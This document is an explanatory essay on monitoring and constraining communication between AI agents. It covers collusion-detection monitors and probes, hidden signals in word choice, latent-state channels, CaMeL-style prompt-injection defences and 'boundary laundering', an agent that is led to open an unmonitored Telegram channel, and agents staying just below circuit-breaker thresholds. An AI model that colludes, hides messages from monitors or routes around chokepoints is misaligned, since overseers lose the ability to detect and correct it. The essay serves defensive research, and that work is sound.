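A form with three fields and eight options in each can be filled in 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 ways, which gives it a free capacity of 9 bits. A 200-word message has about 1,000 letters. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter in English passages, and estimated from their mistakes that English carries about one bit per letter. The figure is low because earlier letters make the next one fairly predictable. At that rate the message carries roughly 1,000 bits, about as much as 111 of the forms.

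A company can decide in advance how to treat each of the form's 512 versions. It can also record how often each version normally appears and investigate if one suddenly becomes common. Neither is possible with the text, because 1,000 bits allow about 10^301 possible messages. A monitor has to judge each message as it arrives and will hardly ever see the same one twice.

An honest message uses most of its 1,000-bit capacity for its ordinary content, so a sender with something particular to say can hide information only in how it words the message. Suppose a delivery notice has ten places where either of two words would do, such as "order" or "purchase". Those choices could carry 10 hidden bits, slightly more than the whole form can carry, but every honest delivery notice contains choices like these too. A high capacity means that a hidden signal would fit, but it is not evidence that one is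 there.

A fixed format can be unsafe even if it carries very few bits. Nine bits are enough to identify any of the 493 markets in the American spectrum auction.

### What monitors catch in the text

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested monitors on simulated committees of three to eight agents. Each committee discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. The evidence favoured one option, but in 1,000 of the discussions one or more members had secret instructions to steer the group towards the other without being noticed. When there were two or more colluders, they could also exchange private messages that the monitor did not see.

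Another 1,900 discussions involved no collusion, though many looked suspicious. In some, agents received the secret instructions but refused to follow them. In others, they coordinated in private for honest reasons or openly preferred the weaker option. Mohsin and Rahman set each monitor to raise a false alarm in 1 percent of these discussions, then counted how many of the 1,000 attempts it caught before the vote.

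| Monitor | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a language model asked to judge each agent | Public messages | 10% |
| ModernBERT, a smaller model trained for the task | Public messages | 18% |
| Classifier based on word counts | Public messages | 20% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, a language model asked to judge each agent | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | Internal activity | 45% |
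| Probe trained mainly on agents told to collude | Internal activity | 86% |

The text monitors missed at least three-quarters of the collusion attempts. Even a 1 percent false alarm rate is a burden when collusion is rare. If a company's agents held 10,000 discussions a month and colluded in ten of them, the best text monitor would catch two or three and raise about 100 false alarms. A reviewer would find roughly one real case in every 40 alarms.

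Text monitors can look much better than this if researchers test them too late. After the vote, the two language models ranked a colluding committee as more suspicious than an honest one 97 percent of the time. Before the vote, they did so 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The votes revealed the collusion, but by then the committee had made its decision.

The two judges were small models, and Mohsin and Rahman did not try the largest commercial ones, which would probably do better. But in 57 percent of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so even an excellent reader would have had little to find. To estimate the most that the public record can reveal, the researchers labelled which option each message supported and trained a program on those labels. It caught only 5 percent of attempts. This can't be the upper bound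 they take it for, because the Mistral model caught 25 percent from the same messages. The labels must have left out useful clues in the tone, hedging or choice of words.

Silent colluders were also less dangerous. Only 19 percent of successful attempts left no public argument for the target option, since an agent usually has to argue openly to win over a committee.

Text monitoring works much better when agents discuss their plans where the monitor can read them. Mohsin and Rahman also tried their methods on another team's recordings, in which agents began colluding openly without being told to. A classifier based on word counts ranked colluding cases above honest ones 89 percent of the time, while their own probe did no better than chance. For the two wholesalers, a monitor's success may therefore depend less on how sophisticated it is than on whether it can read the channel where they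 made their agreement.

Careful reading can also be expensive. To find which agent in a group had caused a failure, *POIROT* (2026) had the agents report on their own work, question one another and vote. This method beat giving the whole log to a single model in eight of nine settings, but on one benchmark it cost 80 to 110 times as much. If a single reading cost 5 cents, the full method would cost between 4 and 5.50 dollars per case. The questioning stage cost the most and improved accuracy the least, so a company could drop it, but the cheaper version still cost 5 to 23 times as much as one reading. Because the method relies on the agents' own reports, it also suits accidents better than collusion, where the agents reporting may be the ones colluding.

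### Reading the model instead of the message

The last two monitors in the table are probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes. It could in theory detect a plan that never appears in the text.

The 86 percent result is weaker than it looks because the probe was mostly detecting that an agent had received the secret instructions. With those instructions in view, it perfectly separated colluders from agents that had received them and refused. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and had it score the same messages again, it ranked a colluder above a refuser only 61 percent of the time. The other probe, which caught 45 percent of attempts, was trained on agents that all had the same instructions and could decide for themselves, so it had to rely on the decision.

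An earlier detector has the same weakness. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a method that flags agents whose activations differ from normal ones, and reports scores of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means catching every attacker without a false alarm. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the method, since its code was not public, and tested it on their committees. It flagged 88 percent of the colluders, but also 85 percent of the agents that had refused to collude.

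That would be unfair to an agent that had behaved well, but it could still be useful. The original method was meant to find agents corrupted by malicious prompts. A company may want to know that its agent has just read a planted instruction, even if the agent ignored it.

Probes also require access to a model's activations. A company that rents a model over the internet usually receives only its text, and it is even less likely to see the activations of another company's agent.

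### Plans divided between agents

Suppose one wholesaler's agent tells builders in the north that it cannot deliver valves before June, and another wholesaler's agent tells builders in the south the same thing. Each message is believable on its own. The two firms may have divided the country between them, or both may just be short of drivers. A monitor that reads only one agent's messages has no reason to suspect collusion.

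Fixed fields make it easier to connect related messages. If every refusal includes a region and a reason, a database can group them in seconds. Comparing every pair of 10,000 plain-English messages would take nearly 50 million comparisons. A language model could instead read each message once and fill in the region and reason. This takes much less computation, but any mistakes the model makes end up in the monitor's data.

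Monitoring also requires someone to have both sides' messages. Reid and colleagues warn that when several agents share a task, there may be no single record of what happened. Even a company that runs all the agents has to assemble one. When the agents belong to different companies, each company has its own agent's messages and the replies, but not the other agent's notes or reasoning. An online marketplace can see what passes through its own system. A competition authority can demand records from both sides, but it usually has to suspect something first.

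This is mainly an inconvenience for ordinary faults, since both companies want to find the cause and can compare logs. With price-fixing, only the two companies can read the whole conversation, and they want to keep it secret.

A company may not know it has this problem. Reid and colleagues point out that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers changes when one of them starts using an agent. The company still controls every agent it installed, but its monitoring now covers only one side of a conversation between machines.

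### Free text in bank payments

Banks have long had to monitor messages that cross company boundaries. An international payment may pass through several banks, which have to check that it does not involve a sanctioned person or organisation. Most of this screening is automatic. A program compares names and addresses in the payment with official lists, and people review the possible matches.

Free-text addresses make payments harder to screen. A filter looking for Cuba might stop a payment to someone who lives on Cuba Street in London. If the country has its own field, the filter can check that field and ignore the street. Partly for this reason, ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages, replaces many free-text entries with separate fields. Swift, which runs the main network for messages between banks, lists "more effective compliance screening" among the reasons for removing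 free-text addresses in its guide *ISO 20022*. According to FedPayments Improvement, a US Federal Reserve site, separate fields can help banks tell similarly named organisations apart, and better detection can reduce false alarms. These are expected benefits, and neither source gives a measured reduction in false alarms.

The banks planned the change in stages. According to Swift's *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments*, in November 2025 they gained the option of a "hybrid" address format, which puts the town and country in separate fields but also allows free text. From 14 November 2026 the network was to reject any payment with a wholly unstructured address. Swift said the deadline "must be adhered to", because only the sender could supply the missing details.

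Banks were not ready in April 2026, when Swift found that 61.2 percent of payments still had an unstructured payer address. On 27 August, after banking communities in several countries had asked for more time, Swift postponed the requirement and promised an update on the timing by December. According to the Bank of England's *ISO 20022*, Britain's system for high-value payments has also put off the change, probably until November 2027, though the Bank has not confirmed that date. The Bank has also dropped its plan to require structured details of a payment's purpose from November 2026, and has set no new date.

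By then more than 98 percent of payment instructions on Swift's network used ISO 20022, but most payments still carried a free-text address inside the new format. Enforcing the rule on time would have stopped large numbers of legitimate payments to make the rest easier to check. Swift had warned that the disruption would hit smaller banks and emerging markets hardest, where many domestic payment systems had no plans to adopt the new address format.

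Even with separate fields, a company's name is still free text. A program can easily confirm that the name field is not empty, but it is harder to determine whether "Havin Bank Ltd" is the sanctioned "Havin Bank Limited" and whether "Haven Banking Co." is a different firm. Banks often use fuzzy matching, which scores two names by how many letters they share or how many changes would turn one into the other. The innocent firm can score about as high as the sanctioned one.

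In sanctions screening, language models match names and addresses more accurately than fuzzy matching does. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, compared the two on 2,756 pairs of names and addresses. On average, the larger models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected 11 percent more true matches. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested and are probably more accurate. But half of the pairs were deliberately difficult, and ordinary payments contain far more easy cases, so a bank might see a smaller benefit.

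The models were also more than 10,000 times slower. If fuzzy matching takes a tenth of a millisecond per pair, comparing a million pairs would take under two minutes, while a model that takes a second per pair would need more than eleven days. Allen and Hatfield therefore used exact and fuzzy matching for the clear cases and sent only the doubtful ones to a language model. This cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy, and using the fastest models halved the remaining time.

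Monitors of AI agents could divide the work in the same way. Rules would check the item codes, quantities and dates, and a language model would read only the parts that rules cannot settle. But a monitor looking for collusion has no equivalent of the bank's list of names.

### Messages that people cannot read

All of this assumes that agents will keep using text. In February 2025 the programmers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko demonstrated an alternative called Gibberlink at a contest in London. Two voice assistants discussing a hotel booking over the phone switched from spoken English to beeps once each had identified the other as an AI system. A video of the demonstration spread widely, and some viewers took the beeps for a secret machine language.

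The programmers had told the assistants to switch to beeps, which carried ordinary English text encoded with freely available software. This saved computing power because neither side had to generate or recognise speech. Someone listening to the call could no longer follow it, but a monitor with the same software could recover every word.

Models that exchange their internal states would be much harder to follow. A language model represents what it has read as long lists of numbers and turns them into words only when it writes. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* argues that this step loses information, because many different internal states can produce the same sentence. For example, an agent might write "the valves will arrive on Friday" whether it is almost certain or guessing. The receiving agent has to infer the sender's state from the words, and the paper argues that errors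 in these inferences accumulate over repeated exchanges. It proposes that developers consider training models to communicate in some other way, though it accepts that human language makes oversight easier.

The argument is theoretical and proves less than it seems to. A wholesaler's agent needs to know when to deliver and perhaps how firm the date is, but not everything in the internal state of the merchant's agent. The merchant's agent could convey both by writing "probably on Friday".

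Still, experiments suggest that models can benefit from communicating without text. Later in 2025, Tianyu Fu and colleagues published Cache-to-Cache, a method in which one model passes its internal record of a text directly to another. Pairs of models that used it were 3 to 5 percent more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and about twice as fast.

A single list of 5,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes 80,000 bits, or 80 times the estimate for a 200-word message. Much of that data may be useless to the receiver, but a person cannot read any of it directly. A company that runs both models could save the numbers and train a probe on them, but the probe would have all the weaknesses that Mohsin and Rahman found.

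Cache-to-Cache also runs into incompatible formats. Different models arrange their internal numbers differently, so it needs a small translating network trained for each pair. Linking twenty models in both directions would take 380 of these, as many as the one-way adapters in the earlier example, and developers might have to retrain them whenever a model changed. Makers of commercial models also rarely let customers see internal states. For now, developers therefore have a practical reason to keep agents from different companies communicating in text that people can read.

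This barrier is another unplanned safeguard, but copies of the same model arrange their numbers in the same way and may need no translator. Two wholesalers that each downloaded the same openly available model could connect their agents directly, and a competition authority that later obtained the messages would find only numbers.

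## What happens when fixed formats are put back on purpose?

A company that cannot follow every message its agents exchange can still require the most important ones to pass through a structured chokepoint, which accepts only messages in a fixed format. Incompatible formats blocked messages wherever nobody had paid for an adapter, but the owner of a chokepoint decides where to put it and what it lets through.

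Suppose the builders' merchant lets its purchasing agent talk to suppliers in plain English but sends every order through a short checking program. The merchant first has to decide which messages the program must check. If it checks only orders, the agent can still ask about threads and delivery times, but a supplier's unchecked reply can mislead the agent.

The merchant also has to choose the fields. If an order contains only an item code from a catalogue of 5,000, a quantity from 1 to 500 and a date in the next 90 days, its free capacity is about 28 bits. A 200-word comments box would add roughly 1,000 bits and undo most of the restriction.

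Who runs the check matters as much as what it covers. The merchant's own program can protect the merchant from an agent that has read planted instructions. But two wholesalers that want to fix prices would let their own messages through, so only an outsider, such as an online marketplace, has a reason to block them.

Finally, the program needs a rule for rejected messages. It could discard them, return them with an explanation or pass them to a clerk. An explanation helps an honest agent correct its order, but it also helps a compromised agent find out what will get through. Clerks' time is expensive. If the merchant's agents send 2,000 messages a day and 5 percent need three minutes of review each, the review takes five hours a day. If 50 percent need review, it takes 50 hours. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face repeated approval requests eventually approve them by reflex.

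### Military gateways and simple grammars

Armed forces keep secret and less secret information on separate networks, but some of it has to cross between them. For example, a ship's position may come from a secret sensor and still be useful to an ally. The US Navy's Radiant Mercury, a gateway from the 1990s, can handle such reports automatically if they follow a standard message format. Its rules can delete the field that names the sensor, make the position less precise and release the rest. Free text normally goes to a human reviewer, because no simple rule can detect whether a sentence gives away a secret.

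This arrangement works partly because one organisation controls both networks and can forbid other connections between them. People can still bypass it. In 2010 the American soldier Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks onto discs, so no gateway examined them.

Language-theoretic security, which Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed around 2011, explains why simple formats are easier to defend. They argue that a program should have an exact grammar for its valid inputs and check that the whole input fits the grammar before acting on any of it. Many programs instead check as they go, so by the time they find a fault near the end of a message, they have already acted on the beginning.

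The Heartbleed flaw, which researchers disclosed in 2014, let attackers read data from a web server's memory. A computer could send a server a short message, state its length and ask for it back. If the sender claimed that a message of a few letters was 64,000 characters long, a vulnerable server returned those letters followed by whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. A program that compared the stated length with the real one would have rejected the request.

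The grammar also has to be simple enough for programmers to check whether two programs accept exactly the same messages. No general method can do this for more complex grammars, so two companies might read the same message differently without knowing it. English has no complete grammar of this kind, and a grammatical sentence can still be a harmful instruction.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

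Agents have to read untrusted text to be useful, so a chokepoint that banned it would prevent much of their work. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts the chokepoint inside the agent instead. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal that an agent should use two language models with different powers.

Suppose the merchant asks its agent to find the valve price in a wholesaler's email, and to order 400 if the price is below nine euros. CaMeL works in four steps:

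1. A planning model reads the merchant's request, but not the email, and writes a short program that sets out what to do.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it under a name that the program can refer to.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which finds the price but cannot place orders or use any other tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from, and checks the company's rules before it lets the program place the order.

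If the email contains a planted instruction to pay a stranger, the planning model never reads that instruction, and the quarantined model cannot pay anyone. But the attacker can still make the quarantined model report a false price. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives a similar example where text planted in a calendar changes the content of an email.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this kind of agent mathematically and finds that planted text cannot add an action to the plan. But the text can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends. Labels that record where each value came from can stop this leak, but they do not protect every plan. For instance, a plan might send 1 if the quarantined model answers yes and 0 if no. Both numbers come from the trusted program, so neither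 has a warning label, but the recipient still learns one bit of information.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes a stricter format, in which the quarantined part of an agent can return only certain types of data, such as whole numbers, and never free text. If the output must be a number, an attacker cannot pass on a planted sentence but can still pass on a false price. The restriction works better for a price check than for a request such as "deal with this customer's complaint", where the agent has to work out what to do from the text itself.

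### Why protected agents can fail together

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that CaMeL can protect every agent in a team without protecting the team as a whole. The researchers built a system in which an orchestrating agent instructed two others, one that searched a database and one that sent emails and chat messages. They asked the system to summarise all the job applications and send the summary to Julie by chat. They had also planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside email address.

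The database agent fetched the records without showing them to its planning model, and the orchestrating agent kept the summary from its own planning model too. The orchestrating agent then asked the messaging agent to send the summary to Julie, in an English sentence that included the summary. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as an instruction from its user, so its planning model read the planted text, and the agent sent the details to both addresses.

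Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction when it reaches the next. They also prove that in any team where agents give orders to other agents, if any tool returns untrusted data, some request will lead one agent to put that data into another's instructions. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of steps, such as looking something up and passing on the result.

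Protecting agents individually is still worthwhile. In a different attack, planted text had to make the database agent open a private database. CaMeL stopped this in all five trials because the attack depended on changing that agent's own plan.

Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' remedy from October 2026, divides every order from one agent to another into two parts: an instruction in plain English, such as "Send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content", and a set of named values, here the recipient and the content. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction and writes a program that uses the values by name, without reading them. The interpreter rejects any order whose instruction depends on anything a tool returned. It also passes on the record of where each value came from, so a company can apply the same rules throughout the team.

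This chokepoint is unusual because it lets the instruction be any sentence and the values contain any text, but the interpreter controls which text a planning model may read as an order. Multi-CaMeL also tracks the material that went into a message, which a signature alone does not do.

### What the protection achieved and what it cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on office, banking, chat and travel tasks, with attacks planted in the material that tools returned. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, out of 949 cases for each model in each setting.

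| Model | No protection | Each agent protected separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from protecting each agent separately. The difference between the last two columns comes from about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all against models from 2025. Every one involved boundary laundering, which supports the researchers' explanation. But the main reason to prefer multi-CaMeL is that its design rules out this kind of failure.

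Although no attack succeeded in 949 cases, the true success rate against any one model could be as high as 0.4 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks in the test may not have been strong enough. In a large public competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. The software can also miss cases where untrusted data affects a value only by deciding which branch of the program runs, so it may accept an instruction that it should reject.

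The researchers measured how much protection reduced performance on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrating agent and four specialists answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, leaving 112. Protecting each agent separately cut the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL cut it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the success rate fell by 13.4 points and then by a further 0.85, a total of about 14 points.

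Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before it knew what the tools would return. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. In several cases, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the orchestrating agent's program continued without adjusting for the change.

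CaMeL also brings back some of the work that language models had removed. Its planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it, so the researchers had to add an exact description of the output format to every tool. Developers need to do this only once per tool, but the Model Context Protocol makes these descriptions optional, so many tools may not have them.

All of these experiments tested prompt injection, not collusion. CaMeL treats its user's request as trustworthy. If a wholesaler tells its agent to propose a minimum price to a rival, the planning model may refuse, but nothing in CaMeL's design would block the request. Multi-CaMeL also assumes that each agent takes orders from only one other agent, which it treats as its user. Rival firms' agents don't take orders from each other, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave communication between equals to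 later research.

### Could sparse networks delay dangerous abilities?

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a different reason for keeping some obstacles between agents. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge from many narrower agents that delegate work to one another. Most safety research assumes instead that one company will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release.

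One example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and an orchestrating agent combines the results. None of them could produce the report alone. If enough agents with different skills could find and hire each other, the network might be able to handle any task, even though no developer had designed or tested it for that.

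When agents are hard to connect, few are connected, and the network gains new abilities slowly. If common standards make connecting them almost effortless, the network could grow faster than people can build safeguards. Among twenty agents, there are three possible teams if only three separate pairs can work together, but more than a million possible teams of two or more if all twenty can. Nearly all of those teams would be useless, but nobody could test them all to find the exceptions.

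Tomašev and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and do not measure how the difficulty of connecting agents affects what a network can do. That difficulty also restrains only some networks. A company that runs a thousand copies of its own agent needs no adapters, because the copies can share tools, memory and formats from the start. If dangerous collective abilities come from large teams of agents inside one company, incompatibility between companies does little to delay them. The argument is stronger if those abilities require specialised tools or private data that belong to many different owners.

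A delay also helps only if people use the time well. The same obstacles would slow down useful networks, such as one that lets a small hospital consult specialist diagnostic agents. So the researchers would let agents trade with each other within designed limits, rather than keep connection difficult.

### Markets with controlled exits

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. Its permeability is how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. In a highly permeable market, a sudden price collapse among agents could quickly spread to people's savings. A sealed market would prevent this but would also be useless, because no valves would reach a builder.

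One of their suggestions is to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. If the merchant's agent could convert no more than 5,000 euros a day, an overnight fault could cost the merchant no more than that before someone noticed. But permeability depends on the choices of everyone who connects to the market, so no single firm controls it. The merchant's limit would not stop a rival from giving its own agent full access to a bank account.

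In the later paper, Tomašev and colleagues add more detailed controls. Agents would obtain outside data through approved gateways instead of browsing the web directly, and a person would check payments and messages before they take effect. The market would also be divided into sections, so that, for example, an agent that runs code could call an agent that holds private data only through a slow, monitored gateway. These deliberately slow gateways would bring back some of the old difficulty of connecting systems at chosen points.

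The researchers acknowledge that every useful exit is also a possible escape route, and that agents could send more requests than people can check. They recommend starting with small markets that have a narrow purpose. Most of the controls are only proposals, so there is little evidence yet of how well they would work together.

### Brakes that have a trigger

Stock exchanges already use controls that slow automated trading in an emergency. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Some shares briefly sold for one cent. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion and describe trading algorithms as one contributor.

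A short pause seems to have helped end the fall. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped trading in a contract when the next trades would have moved its price too far. That afternoon it halted the most important share-index contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause gave buyers time to return, although nobody can be sure prices would have kept falling without it.

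The stock exchanges also had a rule for halting the whole market, but prices had not fallen far enough to trigger it. Within weeks, regulators began pausing trading for five minutes in any large company's shares that moved 10 percent in five minutes, and they later replaced this rule with a system of price limits. Since 2013, the whole market has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, the market closes for the day. The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

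Unlike incompatible formats, these halts are designed as brakes, with a stated trigger and a known end, but they can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, which made it hard to value funds that held the halted shares. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt and dropped it within a week, after the halt had closed the market early on two days. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them.

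Tomašev and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for agent markets. A sudden rise in transactions might first increase fees or slow down the busiest agents, and a more serious alarm would pause everything except essential activity. They expect advanced agents to learn where a fixed threshold lies and stay just below it. If the limit is 1,000 messages a minute, an agent can send 999 a minute, or more than 1.4 million a day, without setting it off. They therefore recommend changing the thresholds and keeping them secret from traders.

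A secret limit also has drawbacks. A wholesaler cannot plan its busiest week around it or tell whether the operator has paused its agent fairly. Stock exchanges publish their rules, so anyone can check that the exchanges have followed them.

Circuit breakers are also much better suited to sudden failures than to price-fixing. If two wholesalers keep brass valves at nine euros every day, there is no unusual price movement to trigger one. Reid and colleagues suggest watching for prices that rise together across supposedly independent sellers, and pausing trade when they do. But honest competitors also raise their prices together when brass becomes more expensive, so someone would have to investigate each alarm before acting on it.

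### Getting around the gateway

A chokepoint only protects against what passes through it. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used planted text to make an agent set up a new chat connection through Telegram, an ordinary messaging service. The agent then received messages from the attacker outside the channels its owner was monitoring. The OpenAI agents that exchanged answers on a public wiki were likewise using a system they had access to for another purpose.

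An owner can limit this by letting an agent contact only approved services, but that also makes the agent less useful. Putting the chokepoint in front of an action that agents cannot perform anywhere else is more practical. A purchasing agent can discuss valves on any website, but it can spend the merchant's money only through the merchant's bank. Similarly, the airline decree and click-box bidding restricted records that companies had to use to sell tickets or win licences, though neither could prevent rivals from telephoning each other.

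Strict gateways may also lose business to lax ones. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful firms may lose customers to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let careful firms charge more. This would work only if buyers valued the certificate, and a merchant that wants cheap valves by Friday may not. When the harm falls on outsiders, as with price-fixing, traders have even less reason to choose the stricter market.

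The owner of a successful gateway gains considerable power because it sees every order, sets the fees and can decide whose agents to admit. A marketplace that also sells valves could give its own agent faster approval. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful companies, or the agents themselves, could take control of the central systems and disable the safeguards or turn them against others. They want several independent bodies to have authority to investigate. The fare database that the American airlines owned together is a cautionary example.

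Rules that require open interfaces could conflict with a chokepoint. A dominant company might reject a competitor's messages to keep customers while claiming to do it for safety. But a regulator that ordered the company to accept every connection could remove a useful check. Openness and safety are compatible if the format is public, the same conditions apply to everyone and someone other than the owner hears complaints. Britain's Open Banking works roughly this way. Cases are harder when a small competitor needs to send information that the format has no field for, because the format's owner then decides whether a new service is possible.

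### Who can impose a chokepoint?

Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two agents share. The tiers help show who has the authority to require a fixed format.

| Tier | Example | Who can require a format |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The merchant's research and purchasing agents | The merchant |
| Federated governance | Agents from many firms in one online marketplace | The marketplace, or the firms by agreement |
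| Open environment | Agents that meet on the public internet | Nobody for everyone, though each firm can restrict its own agents |

A fixed format is relatively easy to introduce in a system with one owner, and it is often useful for reasons besides safety. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as agents withholding information or failing to ask for it. They recommend formats with set fields between agents as one of the most effective remedies. A company therefore has a commercial reason to use them. It can also test the whole system and shut it down.

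Unlike any single member, a marketplace can reject messages that break the format, keep a shared record and require every firm to test its agents together with the others. It can also require controls that members would rather avoid. This matters most for collusion, because a firm whose agent has found a profitable way to keep prices high loses money by stopping it. But the format does not settle what each field means, and the marketplace has no authority over outside channels, so two sellers can still agree on prices by email.

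On the open internet, a firm can protect itself by giving its agent a narrow task and few tools and treating every message as potentially hostile, though this makes the agent less flexible. Alternatively, it can join other firms in adopting voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues consider this second approach immature because no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents, even though the technical standards largely exist.

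An emergency halt is harder still, because no single operator could stop a harmful message spreading through agents on many platforms. American exchanges can stop together because they follow the same rule under one regulator. Reid and colleagues note that an operator might also lack legal protection for the business it interrupted. They expect a shared halt system to be much cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on the open internet, but no standards body has yet brought the operators together to build one.
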